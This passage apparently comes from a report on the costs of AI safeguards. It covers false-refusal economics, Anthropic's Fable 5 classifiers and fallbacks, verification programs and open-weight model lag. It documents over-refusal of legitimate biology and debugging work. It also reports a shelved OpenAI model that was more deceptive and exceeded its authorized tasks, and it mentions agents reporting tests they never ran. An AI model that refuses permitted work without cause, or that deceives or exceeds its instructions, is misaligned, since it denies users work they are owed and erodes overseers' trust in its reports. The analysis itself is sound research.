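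That makes GLM-5.2 easier for legitimate vulnerability researchers to work with. But the comparison isn't quite even, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, while the US models had their companies' usual filters on. Z.ai's own service might block more. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards.

The other model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, is heavily censored in Chinese. When CAISI asked it politically sensitive questions, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. These figures measure slant rather than refusals, so they can't be compared with the rates above. A programmer working in English would probably never notice the slant, but it is an interference cost for users such as an analyst studying Chinese politics in Chinese, who would get distorted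 answers.

How "heavily aligned" a model is therefore varies by subject and isn't a single quantity that rises with capability. A virologist may have more legitimate requests refused by Claude than by Grok, and a historian of modern China may have more refused by Kimi than by either. A frontier model also doesn't have to refuse harmless requests often, since Gemini 3.1 Pro answered nearly all the harmless biology questions.

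### Why developers accept false refusals

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", which meant they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The next version, Fable 5.1, was better at hacking, and Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" for it while working to make its filters more accurate. Fable 5.1 still blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Opus 5 does.

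The case for this is about expected costs. Suppose a request has a probability *p* of coming from someone who would misuse the answer. Let *C<sub>F</sub>* be the cost of refusing a legitimate user, *C<sub>M</sub>* the cost of a successful misuse, and *e* the probability that a refusal would prevent it. Refusing has the lower expected cost when *peC<sub>M</sub>* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C<sub>F</sub>*, or

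*p* > *C<sub>F</sub>* / (*C<sub>F</sub>* + *eC<sub>M</sub>*).

In a hypothetical example, a false refusal costs $20, a misuse costs $20 million, and refusing always prevents the misuse. The threshold for refusing is then about one misuse per million requests, so the developer should refuse a type of request even if 999,998 of every million people who make it are legitimate. For an engineered pandemic, *C<sub>M</sub>* would be vastly higher and the threshold even lower. A company can therefore consider a block worthwhile even when it knows that almost everyone it blocks is innocent.

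The weakest point in this argument is *e*. A refusal prevents little if the person can get the same answer elsewhere, and Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of their 398 dangerous questions. If a refusal prevents only one misuse in twenty, the threshold in the example rises to about one in 50,000. However, Marshall and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were correct, and a weaker model's instructions may not work. The case for strict refusals is therefore strongest for the most capable models, which can give help that people can't get elsewhere.

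*C<sub>F</sub>* can also be much higher than $20. A company under attack may lose hours when a model refuses to analyze the attacker's software, while the attacker, as Campbell and colleagues point out, can use a model without safeguards. Refusals are a bigger problem for an automated defense system, because it may not be able to rephrase the request or ask a person. Developers set the threshold but customers pay most of this cost, so developers may well give the cost too little weight.

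A very high *C<sub>M</sub>* can justify many false refusals, but only if refusing more prevents some harm. Opus 4.6 already refused every prompt in the riskiest group that Weidener and colleagues tested. Opus 4.7 could not improve on that, and it refused more than twice as many harmless prompts. The results don't show a benefit from the change, though it might help against disguised requests, which the test did not include.

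Choosing between Grok 4.20 and Opus 4.6 is harder. Grok 4.20 refused only 3.0% of the harmless prompts, compared with Opus 4.6's 33.3%, but it also refused only 81.7% of the riskiest group. That group includes plausible research on dangerous organisms, so not all of its prompts come from misusers. If they did, the costs in the example would favor Opus 4.6's stricter policy as long as more than about 1.7 requests in a million were misuse. On a separate set of 15 prompts with plainly harmful aims, both models refused every time.

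A developer can also make a model refuse more dangerous requests without making it refuse many more harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous biology questions rose by 28 percentage points, apparently because Google began to block them with a filter outside the model. The rate at which it answered harmless questions changed by no more than about two points.

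## Safeguards on deployed frontier models: Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5

A developer can run the same weights with and without an outside filter, which makes filters easier to study than training. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which is offered to vetted partners, has the same weights as the public Claude Fable 5 but lacks its extra classifiers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 on subjects that don't trigger the classifiers, and about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8 on subjects that do. Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing exploits, so the classifiers remove nearly all of that lead for Fable 5's users.

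Both versions had the same alignment training, so comparing them does not measure the alignment tax. Anthropic also has an earlier version without harmlessness training, which it used in some of its weapons tests. OpenAI's safe-completion experiment had no such version. Anthropic did not directly compare the earlier version with the finished Mythos 5, but it expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities. That expectation is a reason to think the tax on those capabilities is small.

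### How the classifiers worked at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and the development of frontier AI models. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request went to Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice naming the model that had answered. In the API, unless the customer had set up a fallback, the request failed and the API returned the category of the block.

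The biology classifier was the broadest. Anthropic says it intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model's release for everyone by weeks or months.

A test by Anthropic suggests how much Mythos 5 can help biologists. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours with the model to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outperformed all three teams that had one. Anthropic saw this as a warning sign, because a model that replaces scarce expertise could also help someone develop a weapon. No team used Opus 4.8, so the test doesn't show how much a biologist loses when that weaker model answers instead.

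Anthropic added the restriction on AI development for a different reason. It was concerned about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks with weaker safeguards. The restriction also protects Anthropic's business, since its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models. It initially worked differently from the other safeguards, but two days after launch Anthropic changed it to send blocked requests to an Opus model.

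### Independent tests of Fable 5

Outside testers had no access to Mythos 5, so they had to decide how to score the tasks that Fable 5 blocked. They could let another Claude model answer, which shows what a customer with a fallback gets, or count every block as a failure. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, used Opus 4.8 as a fallback in *Claude Fable 5* (2026) because the API refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a news article, gives Vals AI's scores with refusals counted as failures. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports scores calculated both ways for the version released in September, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks.

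| Model and test | Fallback answers counted | Blocked tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index (professional tasks) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1, Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Fable 5.1, Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench (site reliability engineering) | 22.90% | 10.69% |

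The first column for Fable 5 matches Vals AI's own page, apart from a rounding difference of 0.01 points on the index. The two versions' index scores are not comparable, because Vals AI appears to have revised the index in between.

The blocks hardly affected Fable 5's score on the mix of work in the Vals Index. It led Opus 4.8 by roughly five points, and failing every blocked task would have lowered its score by 0.22 points. But on GPQA Diamond, the same classifiers lowered Fable 5's rank from second to 94th.

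The two GPQA scores are enough to estimate how many questions the classifiers blocked. In the notation of the break-even formula,

(1 − *r*)*a* = 55.56% and (1 − *r*)*a* + *rf* = 93.18%,

so *rf* is 37.62%. Neither *a* nor *f* can exceed 100%, which puts *r* between 37.6% and 44.4%. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* gives that model 92.42% on what appears to be the same test. If it did equally well on the blocked questions, *r* was about 41% and Fable 5 got about 93.7% of the remaining questions right.

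With no fallback and Opus 4.8 as the alternative, the limit is 1 − 92.42/93.7, or about 1.4%. The actual blocked share was about thirty times higher. A customer who sent such questions to Fable 5 through the API without a fallback would have gotten far better results from Opus 4.8, at half the price per token.

With the fallback, Fable 5 scored 0.8 points higher than Opus 4.8, which is within the margin of error of about two points. If Fable 5 would have answered the blocked questions as well as it answered the others, the classifiers lowered its score by about 38 points without the fallback and by half a point with it. The loss is probably greater than half a point in professional biology. Both models answer nearly every GPQA question correctly, which leaves little room for the stronger model to score higher. On open-ended research, the difference between the two models, and therefore the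 loss, could be much larger.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, leaves more room for models to improve. Artificial Analysis (2026), which helped Anthropic test Fable 5 before its release, recorded a score of 53% for the model, more than seven points above Opus 4.8. The classifiers diverted 9% of the questions. If Opus 4.8 did as well on those as on the rest, Fable 5 would have stayed ahead even if they had all counted as wrong. It would have lost its lead only if about 14% of the questions had been blocked with no fallback.

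Artificial Analysis saw a fallback on about 8% of tasks across the ten tests in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5% of sessions. The two figures are compatible because graduate-level science questions are more common in the benchmark than in ordinary use. Neither figure is a good estimate for users whose work involves much more or much less science than average, such as virologists or accountants.

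### The disputed figures from Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on long assignments based on finished professional projects, such as parsing a company's financial filing or simulating how plastic fills a mold. Fable 5 fully completed 22.0% of the public tasks, compared with 24.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* adds that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those on which Opus 4.8 took over. These numbers don't fit together. If 35% of tasks had switched models, the overall pass rate would be

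0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% = 21.0%.

An overall rate of 22.0% requires a diverted share of about 15%. The 35% may be a share of something else, such as attempts or individual requests. Until someone explains the difference, 35% is not a reliable estimate of how often Fable 5's safeguards interrupt professional work.

The 5.2-point difference between the tasks Fable 5 handled alone and the diverted tasks doesn't measure how much the safeguards reduced its performance, because the two groups contain different tasks. The safeguards don't explain why Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5, because even on the tasks it handled alone, its pass rate was a point below the 23.8% reported for GPT-5.5.

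These scores are unstable. *Agents' Last Exam*, a later leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, lists Opus 4.8 at 27.0%, GPT-5.5 at 26.6% and Fable 5 at 25.7%. The score for Opus 4.8 is 11 points higher than in the paper by Sun and colleagues, on a similar number of public tasks. Snorkel AI warns that Anthropic may not have served the full Fable 5 during the test, so the result may understate the model's ability. A gap of one or two points on this test is therefore weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

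### What a new classifier did to debugging

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later re-released it with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Mercor, which builds tests of professional work, had scores for the model from before the withdrawal and after the re-release. Comparing these scores is the closest any outsider has come to a controlled test of a deployed safeguard.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5's score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, fell by roughly ten points to 54.8% with the new classifier. Opus 4.8, which answers the requests the classifier blocks, scored 45.3%. The classifier therefore removed about half of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8, though Fable 5 still ranked first.

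Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involve finding faults from the records of a running system, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On tasks that involve connecting software systems, it fell by only two points. On a separate test of professional services, the score fell only from 43.6% to 43.3%. If Anthropic had changed the model itself, that score would probably have changed more, so the classifier is the likely cause of the loss.

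The results for Fable 5.1 support the same conclusion. On SRE Bench, which also tests the work of engineers who keep online services running, 195 of 262 tasks involved a fallback model. Vals AI's percentages imply that Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%. With a fallback, the models solved 32 of 195, or 16%. The diverted tasks may have been harder, but a difference that large suggests the fallback recovered only part of the loss. On Terminal-Bench, only 23 of 267 tasks involved a fallback, and 16 of those still succeeded.

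Engineers who repair failing systems thus seem to lose more than most other programmers. Their work involves probing servers and looking for weak points, which probably resembles the early stages of an attack. The 2024 models that Campbell and colleagues tested refused no requests for log analysis, so newer filters may have introduced this loss.

Ordinary programming shows no such loss. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) had Fable 5.1 attempt 21 web development tasks three times each. It succeeded in 58 of the 63 attempts, the same number as Opus 5, and they noted that it "does security work now".

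### Biology after the August update

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", a set of rules describing what to allow and what to block. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier.

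Fable 5 now answers many more questions about symptoms, lab results and basic biology, and gives doctors more help with clinical tasks. So the great majority of the biology requests it blocked at launch were acceptable by Anthropic's current standards.

The update did little for research biologists. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The company justifies this by saying that helpful and harmful work can look alike. Scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril, for instance, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

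In September, LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 on its biology benchmarks and collected 10,552 attempts. The model still answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one drug development benchmark and refused every long-horizon task. With 93% of tasks blocked and no fallback, Fable 5.1 would have to succeed more than 14 times as often as an alternative model on the tasks it answered to match the alternative overall.

When it did answer, Fable 5.1 avoided several errors that Opus 5 made. In one task, different software tools gave different counts of missing stretches of DNA. Opus 5 combined all the results and counted far too many, while Fable 5.1 counted only the stretches that at least two tools had found. LatchBio couldn't estimate the overall improvement, because Fable 5.1 had answered too few tasks, and those differed in difficulty from the rest.

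Whether Fable 5.1 refused a task depended more on the subject than on the danger. It never refused tasks about zebrafish, mice and other model organisms, and it helped to write methods for cleaning and comparing data. It almost always refused work on antimicrobial resistance and on how viruses escape immunity. It also refused some analyses of the human genome, including analyses of how genetic variants affect a patient's response to drugs, which a hospital might need for ordinary treatment.

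Outside biosecurity, most refusals came after the model had started work. Typically, it had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. Without a fallback, that work is lost. Refusal rates also depended on the software running the model. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in an agent program called Pi and 16.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. On most benchmarks, however, Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi, so practitioners can't assume that one program always causes fewer refusals.

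### The rules now in force

Anthropic has since extended these safeguards to other models. The table shows what happens to a blocked request in its apps, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Subject | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
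| Research biology with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Frontier model development | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

A biologist who upgrades from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 therefore still gets answers from Opus 5 on sensitive subjects. Anthropic added the biology classifiers because Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology than Opus 5, so these users don't get the improvement that would have justified the upgrade.

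The fallback has improved. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* described a system that sent all blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5. Another news article, *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, calls Opus 5 cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. Users therefore lose less when a request is blocked. The improvement helps least with the work that research biologists care about most, because Anthropic says Opus 5 remains weaker than Fable 5 at long projects aimed at new discoveries.

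Security specialists have a worse fallback because their blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which is older than Opus 5. Anthropic tells them to expect high fallback rates from the Fable models, even though these models can help with routine security tasks. Blocked uses of Opus 5 and 5.5 include generating exploits, penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), and searching compiled programs for flaws. Both models allow searching source code for flaws, which is more useful to programmers checking their own code than to researchers examining other companies' products.

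The classifiers check everything the model reads, including search results, stored memories and attached files. A lawyer or an engineer can therefore trigger a block with material they did not write and may not have read. Such blocks may explain part of the one-point loss on Legal Research Bench, although Vals AI does not identify the cause.

The rule on frontier model development covers a few specialized tasks, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that spread training over many machines. Anthropic says most AI research and ordinary programming should be unaffected. The distillation rule blocks requests for a verbatim copy of the model's reasoning, which a competitor could use as training data, but users can still ask the model to explain an answer. Few practitioners need the raw reasoning, though someone investigating why an agent made a serious mistake might.

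### Access for verified professionals

OpenAI verifies security professionals in advance through its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May 2026.

Everyone gets the default GPT-5.5, with the usual safeguards. Verified defenders get the same model with fewer blocks on tasks such as analyzing malware, examining compiled programs and checking that a fix works. The third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was at first a limited preview for people who protect critical infrastructure. It also permits penetration testing and similar work, with stricter checks on users.

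OpenAI illustrates the levels with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. It asked for a working exploit, which a defender might use to check that a repair works. The default version either triggered a warning or refused and offered safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions of React. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit, a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, and instructions for fixing the flaw, but refused to run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber also prepared the attack on a live address, and broke into a test server to show that the attack worked.

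The default version was therefore limited by permission rather than skill, at least on this task. The comparison between the first two levels is more convincing because both use GPT-5.5 itself. GPT-5.5-Cyber had additional training, which might have improved its skill. But OpenAI says it trained the model mainly to be more permissive, did not intend a significant increase in ability, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. OpenAI chose the examples, and they don't show how often a typical security team would be blocked.

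Anthropic has two programs of its own. The Cyber Verification Program reduces the blocks on security work. Organizations that already used Opus 4.8 through it can now use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, but the program doesn't yet include Opus 5.5. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organizations access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards, for internal research and development. A biologist at an approved drug company can therefore use a Mythos model for work that Anthropic says the public Fable models are unsuitable for.

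These schemes change which users face interference. For the same request, *r* might be near zero for an approved company and near 100% for an independent scientist. The life sciences program is for organizations, so students and researchers working alone seem unable to join. A consultant might not qualify either, since work for clients is arguably not internal research. OpenAI's scheme accepts individuals, but since June 2026 it has required those who use its most permissive models to adopt stronger account security. Anthropic's help pages list no verification program for blocked work on frontier model development.

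Even after approval, Trusted Access prohibits stealing passwords, hiding malware and attacking other people's systems. A small company under attack also can't wait for someone to review its application, so the program mainly helps defenders who applied in advance.

### Models that customers could not use

While a developer withholds a model, potential users go without its entire capability advantage. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic initially judged that the available safeguards were inadequate for its Mythos model and let only a few organizations use it. Anthropic released the public version less than three months later.

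A delay of that length can easily reduce users' success more than the blocks that replace it. In the invented example used earlier, the frontier model succeeds on 80% of tasks and the alternative on 70%. Withholding the frontier model therefore lowers the success rate by ten percentage points. Releasing it with 5% of tasks blocked, and sending those tasks to a fallback as good as the alternative, lowers the rate by half a point. An average user would lose as many successful tasks in three months of withholding as in five years of blocking.

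When Anthropic released Fable 5 with a crude biology classifier, programmers and accountants got the better model sooner, and biologists who used the fallback got the model they would have had anyway. This supports the decision to release it. The argument is weaker if the alternative was an earlier release with narrower blocks rather than a delay, and it depends on how dangerous that earlier release would have been.

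Access can also end after a release. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, customers who had built products on it had to replace it. The re-released version had the same name but was markedly worse at debugging. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* similarly complains that test scores taken with the classifiers on can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them.

Some organizations can't use an available model because of its data retention terms. For Mythos-class models, Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the company uses the data to detect malicious activity and not for training. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the secret questions. A law firm or hospital with strict confidentiality rules might have to make the same choice. These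 organizations could use Opus 5 instead, which is compatible with an arrangement under which Anthropic retains no data.

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

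The delay was short. Artificial Analysis reported the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, about two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have appeared. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* also lists results for GPT-6.1 Terra, which is from the same generation as the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Nobody outside OpenAI has published scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, so the size of the lost premium is unknown.

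It may even have been negative for some users. Anthropic restricted Mythos because it could be too useful to attackers, but the same capabilities make it valuable to defenders. A model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions can harm those users directly, such as by reporting tests it never ran or changing files it was told to leave alone. Capability tests that check only the final result may miss such failures. A weaker model that stays within its instructions could easily be the better tool for someone who gives an agent access to company systems.

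## Measuring the gap between the frontier and other models

How much interference a practitioner should accept depends on how far ahead the frontier model is. The break-even formulas express that advantage as a difference between two success rates, but researchers more often express it as a lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a level of ability and a follower reaching the same level. Estimates for open-weight models in 2026 range from two to ten months. They differ partly because researchers tested different things and partly because they used different criteria for deciding that one model had caught up with another.

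### How an index combines many tests

A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years. A mathematics test on which models already score 98% can show little further improvement, and a harder replacement has no scores for older models. An index avoids this problem by estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. The idea comes from school examinations. Marks from two exam papers aren't directly comparable, but if enough pupils took both, a statistician can work out which was harder and adjust the marks to account for it.

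CAISI, the US government testing center, uses a simple version. If model *i* has ability *θ<sub>i</sub>* and task *j* has difficulty *δ<sub>j</sub>*, the model solves the task with probability

*p<sub>ij</sub>* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ<sub>i</sub>* − *δ<sub>j</sub>*)</sup>).

A model has a 50% chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures, then rescales the abilities so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

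The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is also a statistical model fitted to scores from many benchmarks. Its points have no natural meaning, but for reference, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.0 and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scores 158.2.

A single number per model is convenient, but it doesn't show that a model can match the frontier in mathematics and be far behind in programming. This unevenness matters a lot for open-weight models.

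### From points to months

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate covers January 1 to May 28 of that year. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date, and it averaged four months over the whole period.

The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as "not significantly better". To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of those samples, which is a generous rule. If the open-weight model's estimated score has to be strictly higher, the average lag grows to six months on the same data.

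The two rules can give different results for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026. It scores 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 had not caught up. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, at about 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the two models might well count as equal under the generous rule.

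Measuring the gap in points avoids this choice. The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025.

The most recent figures show a shorter lag for the best open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and identifies when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, level with Claude Fable 5.1. Amazon Ergo, the leading open-weight model from a US company, was 177 days behind, level with Claude Fable 5. Kimi scored 337 and Ergo 323, while the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

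Raschka's rule is equivalent to Epoch AI's strict one, so Kimi's three months should be compared with six months rather than four. This suggests that the best open-weight models got closer to the frontier during 2026. The conclusion is tentative because the two estimates use different indices, and one is a five-month average while the other is a snapshot.

The measured lag also depends on the date of the snapshot. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Twenty-nine days later it was 93 days behind, although neither it nor Fable 5.1 had changed. A lag measured on release day therefore shows an open-weight model at its best, and the average customer, who uses the model for some months afterwards, is further behind. Small differences in score can also correspond to large differences in lag, because the frontier advances in jumps. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo are only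 14 points apart in score but 84 days apart in lag. Raschka gives no margin of error for any of these scores.

### Tests that developers can't practice on

Developers know which public benchmarks their customers look at. Benchmark questions can end up in the training data, and even when they don't, a team may keep whichever changes raise its scores. The scores then rise faster than the model's general ability. If open-weight developers do more of this than frontier labs, an index built on public benchmarks will understate how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier.

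CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, gives good reason to think so. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was closer to GPT-5, then about eight months old. The table shows CAISI's scores. Two of the tests are at least partly secret. CAISI wrote PortBench and hasn't published it, and only a few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions.

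| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
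| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

On average, DeepSeek V4 matches Opus 4.6 on the last six tests and is about 16 points behind on the first three. DeepSeek's estimate of a two-month gap and CAISI's estimate of eight months are therefore both defensible, depending on which tests a practitioner cares about.

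Tuning is probably not the whole explanation. DeepSeek V4 also did poorly on the hacking challenges, which are public. The mathematics tests are so easy for current models that they could hardly show a gap even if there were one. The first three tests are all hard, and two of them demand long stretches of independent work.

A broader comparison of 17 benchmarks gives a similar result. In 2026, open-weight models were roughly eight to ten months behind on the eight private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the nine public ones. The comparison uses a simpler method than an index. It measures the time from when a closed model first passes a certain score to when an open-weight model first passes it. Most benchmarks have a threshold every five percentage points. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 passed in January 2025, and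 each counts as a lag of 4.3 months. The comparison includes about 110 such intervals.

The eight-to-ten-month figure may be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, some of which serve a faulty version of the model. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have helped its models pass thresholds early. Choosing which thresholds to include also involved judgment, since a test's thresholds might not count if an important model had never been evaluated on it. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these decisions, and people overruled some. But it would take many such errors to erase the four-month difference between private and public tests.

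Epoch AI's less conventional tests give intermediate estimates of the gap. One of them, listed on its research page *Open-weight models*, tests visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photographs of people's half-built IKEA furniture. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on it in September 2026.

No one has published a comparable private-benchmark estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the lag is still nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones, its 93-day lag would become about five or six months. That is a guess, but probably a better one than 93 days for someone whose work doesn't resemble benchmark tasks.

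### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in American companies doing well. When CAISI evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, it announced that they lagged behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption. A skeptic could suspect that CAISI picks tests on which Chinese models do badly, and nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench.

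CAISI mainly answers that it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also ran DeepSeek V4 on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA score to check that it had configured the model correctly. Some of its findings favor DeepSeek, since it reported that V4 was cheaper than a comparable US model on most tests. The private benchmarks above, most of which have no connection to the US government, also give a lag of eight months or more.

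The weighting is a more serious problem. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five subjects, and DeepSeek V4 took only one test in abstract reasoning and one in hacking. Those two of the nine tests therefore carry 40% of the weight, and both are among the model's three worst results. Someone who mainly wants help with science could reasonably give them no weight.

In July 2026, CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. This time, CAISI left out the abstract reasoning puzzles. On seven of the eight tests given to both open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 scored within about two points of each other. On the eighth, a set of hacking challenges, GLM-5.2 scored seven points higher. That improvement explains some of the change from eight months to six, but leaving out the puzzles may explain some of it too.

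CAISI also gives every model the same software tools and the same token limit, which can penalize a model that needs more tokens to reach the same answer. The Decoder, a news site, describes tests by Lyptus Research in which GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a person 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens, and tasks that take a person 10.5 hours when it had ten million. CAISI's scores also differ from official ones. Opus 4.6 scored 63% on ARC-AGI-2 in CAISI's tests, compared with about 69% on the benchmark's own leaderboard, partly because CAISI averages the results differently. People who pool results from many testers are wary of including CAISI's for this reason, but the lower scores affect US models too and don't obviously bias the comparison.

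Eight months is still a fair estimate for a particular mix of work, but two fifths of that mix is hacking and abstract puzzles, which few practitioners do.

### Cybersecurity

Hacking has the most independent measurements of the gap, because governments want to know how long defenders have before an ability limited to closed models becomes available to everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

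The range reflects two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 separate tasks, from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for specialists with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

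The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not the best closed model of its time. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations and because a model might stall when it can't hack the next machine or when it loses track of a long plan.

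A practitioner probably wouldn't care which of the two it was. In the newsletter *Import AI 465*, Clark takes the longer lag on the simulation as a sign that open-weight models can look strong on narrow tests but generalize less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he isn't neutral, but CAISI's table shows the same pattern.

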